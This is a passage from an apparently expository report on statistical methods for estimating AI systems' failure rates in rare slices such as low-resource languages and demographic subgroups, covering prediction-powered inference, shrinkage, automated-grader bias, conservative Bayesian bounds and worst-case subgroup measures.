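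Their first test estimates the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task, using 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. They knew phi-4's result on every question but used only a random tenth of these results at a time, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times. The questions have known answers, so the test needed no grader. As predictors, they used a small math model's answers, a small general model's answers, or each question's difficulty, measured as the share of about 2,200 earlier models that got it right.

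The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points:

| | Math model | General model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| PPI with a shared λ | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on direct estimates | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Smoothing with task categories | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

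Untuned PPI with a weak predictor increased the error from 0.082 to 0.106 on the paper's scale. The best method reduced it to 0.059. A direct estimate would need nearly 50 labels per task type, instead of 27, to match the best method. Coverage was between 93% and 95% for all the methods.

Pooling alone, which shrinks the direct estimates toward a common average without using a predictor, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. This is probably because phi-4's accuracy varies widely between task types, so the common average is a poor estimate for any one of them. Pooling may help more when slices are more alike, such as languages in which an assistant performs about equally well. With past difficulty as the predictor, correcting each slice's estimate then lowered the error to 7.2. Using the predictor's slice averages in the regression lowered it to 6.1, and using the task categories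 lowered it to 5.9.

A predictor's accuracy on individual cases is also a poor guide to how useful it is for slices. The math and general models predicted phi-4's individual results about equally well (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), but the general model's slice averages were much more useful. The math model did well on math tasks and badly on instruction-following, so its averages misrepresented where phi-4 was strong. Kawano and colleagues expect the same of automated graders, so an evaluator choosing between two graders should also compare how well they track differences between slices.

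The second test treats PRISM as the traffic of one service, divided into 63 slices, one for each combination of 21 language models and three types of conversation. The target is users' average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 100. A tenth of the ratings gives about 108 labels per slice. The gpt-5-nano grader's scores correlated only moderately with individual users' ratings (0.40), but its slice averages correlated strongly with the users' averages (0.93).

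The direct estimate had a typical error of 2.5 points on the satisfaction scale. Smoothing with the grader reduced it to 2.3, and adding three facts about each response reduced it to 1.5. In one sample that Kawano and colleagues examined in detail, smoothing reduced the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of slices with the noisiest direct estimates. Correcting those slices' estimates without smoothing reduced the average width only to 12.

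One of the three added facts is whether the user preferred the response to the alternatives on screen. Users rated the responses they chose 82 on average and the others 54, while the grader's average scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from this human feedback. A company whose assistant gives one answer at a time has no such record, although it might have other feedback, such as whether the user rephrased the question.

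Neither test covers very small slices. The smallest PRISM slice had about 42 labels. In the benchmark test, Kawano and colleagues left out a task type on which phi-4 made no mistakes, and in each sample they dropped any slice whose labels were all the same. With only ten labels per slice, many more slices would have identical labels and be dropped.

### How graders do in rare languages

These methods work best when a grader's average for each slice is accurate, or is wrong in a similar way across slices. There is good evidence that often neither is true when the slices are languages.

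*BabelJudge* (2026) tested a language model as a grader in four languages. The grader was 83.5% accurate in Hindi and 66.0% accurate in Swahili. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers being compared, its Swahili verdict stayed the same only 48% of the time. Padding misled the grader more easily in Hindi than in English, even though the answers were padded in the same way. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found that graders did better in European languages than in Asian and African ones. When one answer was in English and the other was in another language, most graders preferred the English answer whether or not it was correct.

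Random mistakes mainly make the grades less informative, but consistent leniency biases the slice average. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that graders gave higher scores in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. With one pass mark for 23 languages, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. The gap was 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. Both models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which may be less lenient. But a newer grader with the same tendency would understate failure rates in the languages where human labels are hardest to get.

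Because the leniency follows a pattern, an evaluator could try to model it by adding the amount of training text in each language to the regression. Labels from Swahili and Hebrew would then help correct the grades in Welsh. This requires labels from several such languages, and Welsh could still be an exception to the pattern.

Few researchers check their graders in the languages where they use them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers on language-model graders, of which only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that these papers often trusted the grader too much, and many relied on a single one.

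*PowerBench* (2026), a multilingual study of how language models respond to requests that would shift power, checked its grader against human labels on 60 transcripts, all in English. On the main English test, the grader counted 16% of responses as refusals, while a second grader counted 12%. But the two agreed on whether refusals rose or fell in 71 of 75 comparisons between the main test and other versions of it. So an unchecked grader may be good enough to show whether an update made an assistant worse in Welsh, but not to show that the assistant fails less than 5% of the time.

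Specialist subjects may pose similar problems. Martinon and colleagues warn that a grader reliable on arithmetic may struggle with clinical guidelines or records of running code. A hospital whose doctors have checked a grader on common conditions can't assume it will be as good on rare ones.

### Putting limits on the grader's mistakes

Even without knowing exactly how accurate a grader is, an evaluator may be able to say how bad it could be. Epidemiologists use a formula for imperfect screening tests that works for graders too:

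θ = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags. In the Welsh example, the estimated failure rate is (12.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 10%. If the evaluator knows only that the catch rate is between 60% and 90% and the false alarm rate is between 2% and 8%, the failure rate must be between 5.5% and 18.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for three failures in 20 labels is much wider, at 3.2% to 37.9%.

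The narrower range depends entirely on those limits. If the catch rate in Welsh could be as low as 40%, the top of the range rises to 28%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into a statistical model. The model uses the human labels and the automated grades to estimate the failure rate together with the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate, and keeps the grader's two rates within set ranges. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Fitting the model separately for cases where the grader was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These results are for overall failure rates, so they don't show how well the method works for a rare language.

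If the assumed limits on the grader's false alarm and catch rates are wrong, collecting more data won't remove the bias in the estimate. The limits on false alarms matter most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10%, an error in the assumed false alarm rate shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed catch rate.

Shen and colleagues set the limits from the human labels, using ranges that should contain each rate with 75% probability. With ten labels, these ranges are very wide. Suppose the human finds one failure, and the grader flagged that answer but none of the nine good ones. The range is then 35% to 94% for the catch rate and 1% to 19% for the false alarm rate. If the grader flags 12.5% of all the Welsh conversations, any failure rate from 0% to 33% fits those limits.

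English labels would give much tighter limits, but the evidence on rare languages suggests that those limits would often be wrong for Welsh. Shen and colleagues leave transferring such limits between tasks to future work. Until someone shows that this transfer works, an evaluator could try several sets of limits and report how much the answer changes.

### Generated cases and generated opinions

In 2023, van Breugel and colleagues fitted a generative model to a test set, used it to produce extra records for small groups, and measured how well a predictive model did on these synthetic records. In their experiments, this estimated the predictive model's performance in small groups more accurately than testing on the few real records did.

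The synthetic records contain no new observations of the group, though. If a hospital has six records of Hispanic women over 80, most of the generator's information about such patients comes from other patients' records. Generating 10,000 records removes nearly all the sampling noise but leaves any error in how the generator models the group. An evaluator should therefore treat the result as a borrowed estimate, and could combine it with the direct estimate by using it as a predictor in a Fay–Herriot model.

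More recently, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked language models to estimate what share of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. Asking the same model repeatedly improved accuracy only slightly, because it gave nearly the same answer each time.

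Women are a large group, and models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Amin and colleagues expect larger errors for rare groups and for groups that combine several attributes, and they consider human judgment indispensable for these groups. Even if a model were as accurate for such a group as they found it to be for women, ten ratings from the group's members would be more informative than one estimate from the model.

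## Bounding the worst case without assuming that slices are alike

Shrinkage and automated graders both narrow the range of plausible failure rates for a slice by assuming something about how it relates to other data. Safety engineers and specialists in robust statistics are wary of such assumptions when a failure could kill someone and there are too few labels to show whether the assumptions are wrong. They instead report a bound that holds even in the worst case consistent with the evidence.

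An overall test can't provide such a bound for a rare slice. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that must fail less than 5% of the time. It fails 2% of the time for most users but 15% of the time for a subgroup that makes up 1% of use. A random audit of 400 cases would include only about four from the subgroup, and the system would pass it 85% of the time. A random audit would need 31,200 cases to have an 80% chance of approving a subgroup of that size that did meet the standard.

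### Starting from one defensible belief

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011 for safety-critical software. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and when there are few labels, the prior's exact shape can determine the answer. Engineers can rarely justify that much detail, but they may be able to use earlier tests and design reviews to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

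Call this prior confidence c and the rate it refers to ε. The evaluator wants to know how confident to be that θ is below some less demanding limit p, after n labels with no failures. Many prior distributions are consistent with the statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence:

- The probability c could lie anywhere between 0 and ε. A clean record supports the claim least if all of it lies exactly at ε, because a system with that rate is the likeliest of the good ones to have failed by now.
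- The remaining 1 − c could lie anywhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst case puts it all just above p, where a bad system is most likely to produce a clean record.

Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence that θ ≤ p is at least c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With c = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and p = 0.01, twenty clean labels give

0.9 × 0.980 / (0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.818) = 0.915

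After 200 clean labels the figure is 0.982. The result depends heavily on c:

| Prior confidence that θ is at most 0.1% | Confidence that θ is at most 1%, after 20 clean labels | After 200 clean labels | Clean labels needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 40.4% | 569 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 85.9% | 326 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 98.2% | 83 |

The exact bound without a prior needs 299 clean labels to get below 1% at 95% confidence. Conservative inference needs fewer if the prior confidence is above about 56%, and more if it is lower. However, the 95% in the exact bound describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated samples, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this system.

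No number of clean labels can support a claim stricter than ε. The evaluator has not specified how probability is spread below 0.1%, so the true rate could be exactly 0.1%.

### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to deaths per mile. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study used the standard calculation without a prior and found that a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

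If the developer aims for a vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver and has 90% prior confidence in having built one, conservative inference requires 69 million miles without a death. With only 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million miles.

Prior confidence might come from a separate safety system that can stop the vehicle. Such a system can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues want the assessment to count that verification as evidence, which the standard calculation leaves out.

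Developers have another reason to be careful with clean records. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that a developer who sees a catastrophic failure will normally redesign the robot, which makes the old data obsolete. The data for the current version therefore almost always show no such failures, and combining them with a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can give a very optimistic estimate.

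### What a single failure does

The formula above applies only when no failures have been observed. If the system fails once, the least favorable prior puts the whole probability c at a failure rate of zero, which the observed failure rules out. Confidence therefore drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a second belief, that the failure rate can't be below some very small value. If the evaluator in the earlier example is certain that the rate is at least 1 in 100,000, one failure in 200 labels cuts the confidence from 98.2% to 6.2%. The evaluator then needs 764 labels with no second failure to reach 95%, compared with 473 for the exact bound. In the road-testing example, if 43 people die during testing, conservative inference requires 79 billion miles to show that the vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers, while RAND's method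 requires 5 billion.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version, in which the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of failure rate. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assessor needs 4,602 successes in a row to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. The requirement rose to 46,861 when the paper kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and assumed the worst case within each range. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior inside the ranges, which few assessors could defend.

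The type of failure can matter too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. They assess it on a narrow slice, such as dry daytime driving in a city at a certain speed. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed once, further success can restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log records that the monitor missed a danger, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, confidence falls to zero permanently. This is because a good monitor might fail only by stepping in needlessly, in which case a monitor that missed a danger can't be good. The less detailed log therefore supports a more optimistic conclusion about the same events. An assessor can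 avoid the permanent loss of confidence by justifying a separate minimum for each type of failure.

### The worst group above a chosen size

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with one slice at a time, and someone has to name that slice. *Worst-case subpopulation performance* covers every group above a chosen size, including combinations of attributes that nobody thought to check. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), which expands on a 2021 conference paper, describes the measure. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes, such as language, age and conversation length, and a minimum share of use, α. The measure is the highest average loss among all groups that these attributes can define and that make up at least α of use. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the highest failure rate among those groups.

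Suppose an assistant fails in 4% of ordinary conversations, which make up 90% of traffic. It fails in 10% of long conversations, which make up 8%, and in 40% of conversations that mix languages, which make up 2%. The overall failure rate is 5.2%. To find the worst group with a 5% share, the evaluator takes all the mixed-language conversations and fills the remaining 3% with long ones:

(2% × 40% + 3% × 10%) / 5% = 22%

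| Smallest group considered (share of traffic) | Highest failure rate of any such group |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |

The evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest group size at which the assistant still meets it. If 20% is acceptable here, that size is 6% of traffic, so every group at least that large is within the limit.

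In practice the evaluator doesn't know these failure rates and sees only whether each labeled conversation failed. Picking the worst 5% of conversations by outcome would select the failures themselves and give a rate of up to 100%. Li and colleagues instead fit a model on one part of the data to predict the failure rate from the attributes. They apply it to the other part, average its predictions for the 5% of conversations it ranks as riskiest, and correct that average using the actual outcomes. The result is essentially the observed failure rate among those conversations. They then rotate the parts so that every conversation contributes.

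This estimate can miss the worst group. If the fitted model doesn't predict a high risk for mixed-language conversations, it will put other cases in the top 5%, and the estimate will usually be too low. Li and colleagues prove limits on the error, but these depend on how well the model predicts losses, and they grow in proportion to 1/α. The estimate also gets noisier as the group gets smaller. With 5,000 labels, the riskiest 5% contains 250 cases, and an estimated failure rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The riskiest 0.1% contains five cases, and the standard error for the same rate is 18 points.

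Li and colleagues tested the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, the models' average loss was up to six times the overall average. A simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones even for these patients, which supports using the simple one.

They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, all with accuracies of about 60%. The model with by far the best worst-case result was also the most accurate on images from later years, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. The model with the lowest average loss did worst on the later images. This suggests that the worst-case measure can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in averages, but it is only one comparison of four models, and its smallest groups were far larger than a slice with ten labels.

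### Bounds on many groups at once

An evaluator may want a separate bound for every group, all holding at once. The Bonferroni correction provides this but ignores overlap between groups. Women over 80 are also women, so errors in the two estimates tend to go together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this with a bootstrap. In each resample, they scale each group's error by group size and record the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest errors determines the margin for every group. The same approach works for infinitely many groups, such as all possible age ranges.

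Cherian and Candès distinguish between *certifying* a group as acceptable and *flagging* it as a problem. Wrongly certifying a group is the more serious mistake, so they limit the chance of making even one such mistake. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are false. They applied the method to COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people. With the expected share of false flags limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of people under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

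The method is much less useful for rare groups. In its basic version, a group with 1% of the data gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 10%, although the difference in sample size justifies only about three times the width. Cherian and Candès call the resulting bounds for small groups practically unusable. A rescaled version fixes this for groups above a chosen share of the data, such as 1%. Below that share, halving a group's size still makes its margin four times as wide.

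The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 cases in total, the 90% bounds were all correct at once only 81% to 87% of the time. For a few small slices, exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction are therefore safer.

Those bounds can be very loose. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns AI advice on clinical actions, reports a subgroup with 42 cases and no errors. On its own, that record would give a 95% upper bound of 6.9%. The paper makes so many claims at once that it allows each only a 0.004% chance of being wrong, which raises the bound to 21.6%. Two other standard formulas give 34.8% and 62.0% for the same data, so some of the looseness people complain about comes from the choice of formula.

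### Failures and slices that nobody has seen

Testers can't compute a bound for a slice or a type of failure that they have never come across. They can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*, and the classic estimate of it is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of cases

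Suppose testers read 200 conversations and find 30 failures of 12 types. Seven types appear once each, and the other five appear more than once. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new type of failure is 7/200, or 3.5%. To see why, imagine setting aside each of the 200 conversations in turn and comparing it with the other 199. Seven of them contain a type of failure that the others don't.

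The same method works for slices. If four languages appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 0.4% of traffic is in languages missing from the sample. Even if the assistant fails in all of that traffic, this adds about 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But we can't tell from this estimate how well the assistant performs in any of those languages.

Developers usually check their results as they go and stop testing when the figures look good enough. An ordinary upper bound isn't valid then, because a developer who keeps looking will eventually see a favorable result by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

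To rule out a missing mass of 10% or more, the test works like a bet in which a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.1 after each session without a new type of failure and by 0.1 after a session with one. If the missing mass is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. In either case the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 5%, so reaching it is good evidence that the missing mass is below 10%. This takes 32 sessions in a row with nothing new, compared with 29 for a test whose length the developer fixes in advance.

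Testers usually find many new failures at the start, and each would cost this gambler 90% of their money. Li and colleagues therefore average over many gamblers, who bet different amounts and start at different times. This works because the missing mass can only fall as testers see more types of failure.

They tried it on about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding agents. They used a language model to judge which sessions contained failures, and grouped the failures into 538 types. The bound held throughout testing in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%, and was tighter than standard bounds based on Good–Turing. But showing that the missing mass was below 10% took 3,045 labels on average. A version that combined a cheap automated grader with occasional trusted labels needed only 896 trusted labels, but had to run 8,943 sessions.

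These numbers are far beyond what an evaluator could collect for most rare slices. The result also depends on what counts as a new type of failure, and it gives a rare disaster the same weight as a rare nuisance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Acting on loose bounds

A bound of 20% or 40% is too loose to show that a system is safe for a slice, but the evaluator may still be able to act on it. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies a system that silences false alarms in intensive care. The system met its overall limit on silencing real alarms, but in most runs it exceeded the limit for patients with a certain combination of sensors. The paper concludes that certifying such small groups separately "cannot pay for itself". It suggests leaving the alarms on for those patients,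 which has little downside. A company could similarly send Welsh conversations to human staff until it has enough labels.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting a group as unresolved when it is too small to certify. If someone suspects harm in such a group, the paper suggests looking at how the system makes its decisions, including which information it uses and how that information relates to group membership.

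Developers can also release a system in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping" for autonomous vehicles. A developer starts with limited use, applies conservative Bayesian inference to bound the risk over the next stretch of driving, and expands use as the record of safe driving grows. Bishop and colleagues consider a process like this inevitable, since road tests alone can't establish the required level of safety before release. Staged release still exposes the first users to a risk that nobody has measured well.

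### Where the prior confidence comes from

Conservative Bayesian inference can give much stronger conclusions than the other methods here, but with few labels those conclusions come almost entirely from the prior confidence. In the earlier example, twenty clean labels raised confidence only from 90% to 91.5%. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying strong enough prior beliefs for autonomous vehicles "remains an unsolved problem".

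In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors might arrive at a figure. Experts review independent test results, the quality of the development process and the record of comparable systems, then follow a formal procedure to turn their judgment into a probability. Such procedures, which assessors of nuclear risk have used, are meant to make the judgment open to scrutiny and less prone to bias, but they don't guarantee a single correct number. If several values of c are defensible, the assessor should show how the conclusion changes with each.

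The formulas also assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence changed the conservative results considerably.

Evidence about a system's design can sometimes support prior confidence for a rare slice without comparing it with other slices. If ordinary software prevents an assistant from issuing refunds above $50, engineers can test that limit directly, and it applies in Welsh as much as in English. They have no similar way to verify that the assistant's answers in Welsh are correct.

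An evaluator might instead rely on the assistant's record in other languages. If its failure rate is at most 0.1% in 45 of 50 languages, the evaluator might be 90% confident that the same is true in Welsh. This assumes that Welsh is no more likely than the other languages to be one of the exceptions, so the bound would depend, as shrinkage does, on slices being alike. Showing that the rate is that low in even one language would also take about 3,000 labels without a failure.

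## Whether rare slices resemble common ones

Estimating an assistant's failure rate in Welsh from its record in English, Polish and Hindi requires an assumption about how Welsh relates to those languages. Evaluators usually assume that the languages are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes them.

Slices can be exchangeable even if their failure rates differ widely. Fifty languages with failure rates from 1% to 40%, for example, can be exchangeable if the evaluator has no idea which ones have the high rates. Shrinkage still works with rates this varied, but it moves the estimates less.

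Evaluators usually have some idea which slices will fail more often, though. The web has far less Welsh text than Polish, and an evaluator who knows this should expect more failures in Welsh. The two languages are then no longer exchangeable, but they may become so again once the statistical model accounts for the difference in text. In the Fay–Herriot model, a regression accounts for the recorded differences, so only the departures from that regression have to be exchangeable. *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) gives an example from economics, where countries might be exchangeable only within the same continent or trade agreement.

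The choice of which slices to pool also matters. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which is about patient subgroups, describes exchangeability as often reasonable across the levels of a single variable, such as region, but as a much stronger assumption across variables as different as sex and region. An evaluator likewise has better grounds for shrinking failure-rate estimates for different languages toward each other than for shrinking estimates for languages, age groups and topics toward one common value.

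### When small slices fail more often

A slice's size may predict its failure rate. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls the assumption that it doesn't *size-ignorability*. This assumption is doubtful for AI systems, because a slice that is rare in use may also be rare in the training data. For example, few people write Welsh, which is partly why few use an assistant in Welsh, and it also means the model probably saw little Welsh in training. The slices with the fewest labels may therefore have the highest failure rates.

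Suppose an assistant fails 3% of the time in each of 40 common languages and 15% of the time in each of 10 rare ones. The evaluator has 400 labels from each common language and 20 from each rare one. Across the 50 languages, the average failure rate is 5.4% and the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points. For a rare language, the shrinkage weight is

d = 0.15 × 0.85 / 20 = 0.006375

γ = 0.048² / (0.048² + 0.006375) = 0.265

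and the estimate averages 0.265 × 15% + 0.735 × 5.4% = 7.9%, about half the true rate. The table compares this with three alternatives:

| Estimate for a rare language (true rate 15%) | Average estimate | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 15% | 8.0 |
| Shrunk toward the plain average of all languages | 7.9% | 7.4 |
| Shrunk toward an average fitted by Fay and Herriot's method | about 3% | about 12 |
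| Shrunk toward a regression on training-data share | 12.1% | 2.9 |

Shrinking toward the plain average slightly reduces the typical error, but it makes all the estimates too low. If the evaluator averages the direct estimates for the ten rare languages, their errors partly cancel and the typical error falls to 2.5 points. The average of the ten shrunken estimates is still about 7 points too low. A rare language would need nine failures in 20 labels for its shrunken estimate to reach 15%, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

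Fay and Herriot's fitting method does much worse here because the precise estimates, which influence it most, all come from common languages. It estimates a typical failure rate of 3.1% and a standard deviation between languages of about 1 percentage point, so the labels from a rare language get a weight of less than 2%.

The last row shows the result if the evaluator adds each language's share of the training data to the regression, which then predicts 3.75% for the common languages and 12% for the rare ones. This reduces the average shortfall from 7 points to 3. Although the regression explains 90% of the variance between languages, its estimates are still too low for every rare language. Its estimate of the typical error for the rare languages would also be too low, at about 1.5 points, half the real figure.

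Giving every language 20 labels doesn't fix this. The plain average is still 5.4%, so the estimates for the rare languages are just as far off as in the second row.

### Using size as a predictor

Economists have studied this problem in estimates for schools and neighborhoods. Hull and Kolesár (2026) show in *Shrink Responsibly* that shrinking a single unit's estimate toward the overall average makes it more accurate only when the unit's true value lies within √(2 + d/σ²) standard deviations of that average, where d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate and σ² is the variance of true values across units. The rare languages lie 2 standard deviations above the average. With 20 labels per rare language the limit is 2.18, so shrinkage helps slightly. With 28 or more, the limit falls below 2 and the direct estimate is more accurate.

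Hull and Kolesár prove that shrinkage is guaranteed to improve overall accuracy across units if the outlying units don't tend to have larger standard errors. In data from a North Carolina school district, this condition seems to hold for elementary schools but not for middle schools, where the low-performing schools had noisier estimates. Rare languages with high failure rates break the condition in the same way. Shrinkage can still help on average when the condition fails, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

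Smaller groups can also have better outcomes than larger ones. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) examined estimates, by childhood neighborhood, of how likely Black children from poorer families are to reach the top fifth of incomes. Neighborhoods with few such children had noisier estimates and, on average, better outcomes, so standard shrinkage made their estimates too low. For a few measures of mobility, the shrunken estimates led to worse choices of neighborhood than the raw ones.

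Chen proposes estimating how the mean and spread of the true values change with the standard error, then shrinking each estimate toward the mean for units with similar standard errors. In simulations based on the neighborhood data, this method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in mean squared error for all 15 measures. Standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures.

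An AI evaluator can do something similar without knowledge of the training data, because the number of labels in each slice is always available. If the evaluator chose those numbers, the slice's share of traffic is a better predictor. Both predictors need enough small slices to show the trend. In the example, the ten rare languages have 200 labels between them, so their average failure rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. That is enough to show that the AI fails more often on rare languages than on common ones, even though 20 labels give little information about any one language.

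### Groups that combine several attributes

The best evidence that small slices resemble larger ones comes from groups defined by several attributes, such as Hispanic women over 80. If the effects of sex, age and ethnicity add up, the failure rate in this small group can be predicted from the rates in larger groups that share its attributes, such as women or people over 80.

Khodak and colleagues tested this by removing parts of SureMap on the task of predicting incomes from census records. Each version kept an effect for the individual group. Adding a shared overall level improved accuracy when data were scarce, and adding effects for race, sex and age improved it much more. Adding effects for pairs of attributes then made the estimates slightly worse. When SureMap also used data from other states, the pair effects made no difference.

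This result comes from one income model, and it doesn't show that combinations have no effect. With little data, estimating a real but modest pair effect can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. The test also left out the smallest groups, where an unusual combination would be hardest to detect.

Herlihy and colleagues used *goodness-of-fit tests*, which check whether adding terms to a regression improves its fit by more than chance would. On the hospital data, adding race, age and sex to a regression that already included clinical facts about each group improved the fit for accuracy, the false positive rate and the share of patients selected for extra care. So the groups aren't exchangeable given the clinical facts alone, and the model needs the demographic attributes too. This is consistent with the benchmark test by Kawano and colleagues, in which pooling alone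 added little.

On the speech recognition data, Herlihy and colleagues found that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects when they treated each audio clip as independent. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, which is the sounder approach, a model that added the two effects was sufficient for all five systems. They conclude only that there is evidence for separate effects of race and gender, and say that the data can't rule out a combined effect.

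Ruling out a combined effect of two traits, such as race and sex, takes a lot of data. With two races, the combined effect is the gap in failure rates between women and men of one race minus the same gap for the other race. Suppose each of the four groups has 20 labels and a failure rate of about 10%. The standard error of the combined effect is then 13 percentage points, twice that of a single group's failure rate, so a test would usually miss a combined effect of 10 points.

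These tests can also indicate effects that don't exist. Herlihy and colleagues made artificial versions of the hospital data in which they knew what determined the outcome. In one version, the group rates depended only on the average number of diagnoses, yet the test showed a highly significant combined effect of age and race.

### Sparse conversation groups and languages

Kawano and colleagues reported that the slices of the PRISM conversations with the least precise estimates also had the lowest user satisfaction. They ranked the slices by standard error, which depends on how much the ratings vary as well as on how many there are, so the link between slice size and satisfaction may be weaker than it looks. But shrinking the estimates for these slices toward the overall average would make the slices look better than they are.

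The evidence on languages is much stronger. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested seven openly downloadable language models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. They sorted the languages into five tiers by how much digital text and other data exist for each:

| Language tier | Average score, understanding | Average score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43% | 38% |
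| 2 | 46% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 (most resources) | 68% | 71% |

Not every benchmark covers every language, so these averages could differ partly because the languages were tested on different benchmarks. But the order of the tiers was the same when Uppadhyay and colleagues standardized the scores within each benchmark, and the difference between every pair of tiers was statistically significant.

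The models also largely agreed on which languages were hardest. An evaluator with few Welsh labels for a new model might therefore learn more from how other models do in Welsh than from how the new model does in English. Features such as script, language family, resource tier and distance from English explained 79% of the variance between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning. The remaining differences between languages had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points in understanding and 2.5 in reasoning.

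Some of the apparent gap between rare and common languages may be a gap between English and all other languages. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same content and questions in different languages. Across 16 languages, the average gap was 0.077 on their scale when the baseline was English, but only 0.016 when it was Portuguese. The smaller gap suggests that data from Portuguese or Polish may be a better guide to performance in Welsh than data from English, though languages with fewer resources still tended to have larger gaps.

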